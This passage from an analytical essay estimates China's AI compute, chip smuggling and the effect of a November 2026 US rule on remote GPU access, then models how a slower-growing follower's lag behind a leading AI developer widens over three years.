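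If China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's total, Huawei's 2026 output would increase China's stock by 44%. Nvidia's output that year would more than double the world's total. If China got only Huawei's chips, its share would fall from 10% to under 7% in a year, even without counting other chipmakers' output.

China would therefore need foreign chips to keep up, and it has obtained many of them through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute.

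### The US rule on remote access

Renting chips abroad has been another way around the controls. In early November 2026, Moonshot was seeking access to Nvidia chips in Europe because US law did not then stop cloud companies from renting them to Chinese customers, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Later that month, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this route. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

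The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centers already providing such compute have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

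Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% of their BF16 speed, roughly the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. A Chinese developer might still spread experiments and customer queries across small, unlinked sites, but splitting up a large training run this way would be much harder.

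Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall another six months behind every year. Its lag of about five months would grow to 11 months after one year and 17 after two. The effect would be smaller if each release brought a larger improvement, if the US government granted licenses or if Moonshot found other chips.

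A one-time loss of chips, unlike slower growth, widens the gap only once. If a follower lost half its compute and then grew as fast as before, the gap would double. At 4.5-fold annual growth, that would add three to six months to the lead, depending on how much the follower could copy.

### Two developers over three years

Suppose a leader has 10^27 FLOP of R&D compute a year, a follower has 10^26, and both devote the same share to training and experiments. If both developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the gap stays tenfold. The lead stays at 18 months if the follower copies nothing, or at nine months if it copies everything immediately.

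Suppose the follower's compute grows only threefold a year, while the leader's still grows 4.5-fold. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' simple model, without labor, and assumes software adjusts immediately to changes in compute.

| Years from now | Leader's R&D compute in FLOP | Follower's R&D compute in FLOP | Compute gap | Lead without copying | Lead with immediate copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
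| 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 15 | 22 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 23 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 34 | 28 months | 14 months |

These leads are backward-looking. If the follower copies nothing and its compute keeps tripling every year, it will need 38 months from the end of year three to reach the level the leader had then, up from 25 months at the start.

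Slower growth for both developers would also lengthen the lead. If their compute only doubled each year from now, the lead without copying would rise from 18 months to 38 in three years, even if the compute gap stayed tenfold. Such a slowdown is plausible, since Whitfill and colleagues read OpenAI's spending projections as implying slower compute growth from about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by seven years, compared with a simple extrapolation of the 2019–2025 trend.

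In the table, copying affects the lead more than three years of slower growth does. By the third year, a follower that copies nothing is 14 months further behind than one that copies everything, while slower growth adds ten months to the lead without copying and five months with it. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips each company would have in 2029, but not how much the follower would copy, could still be wrong about the lead by more than a year.
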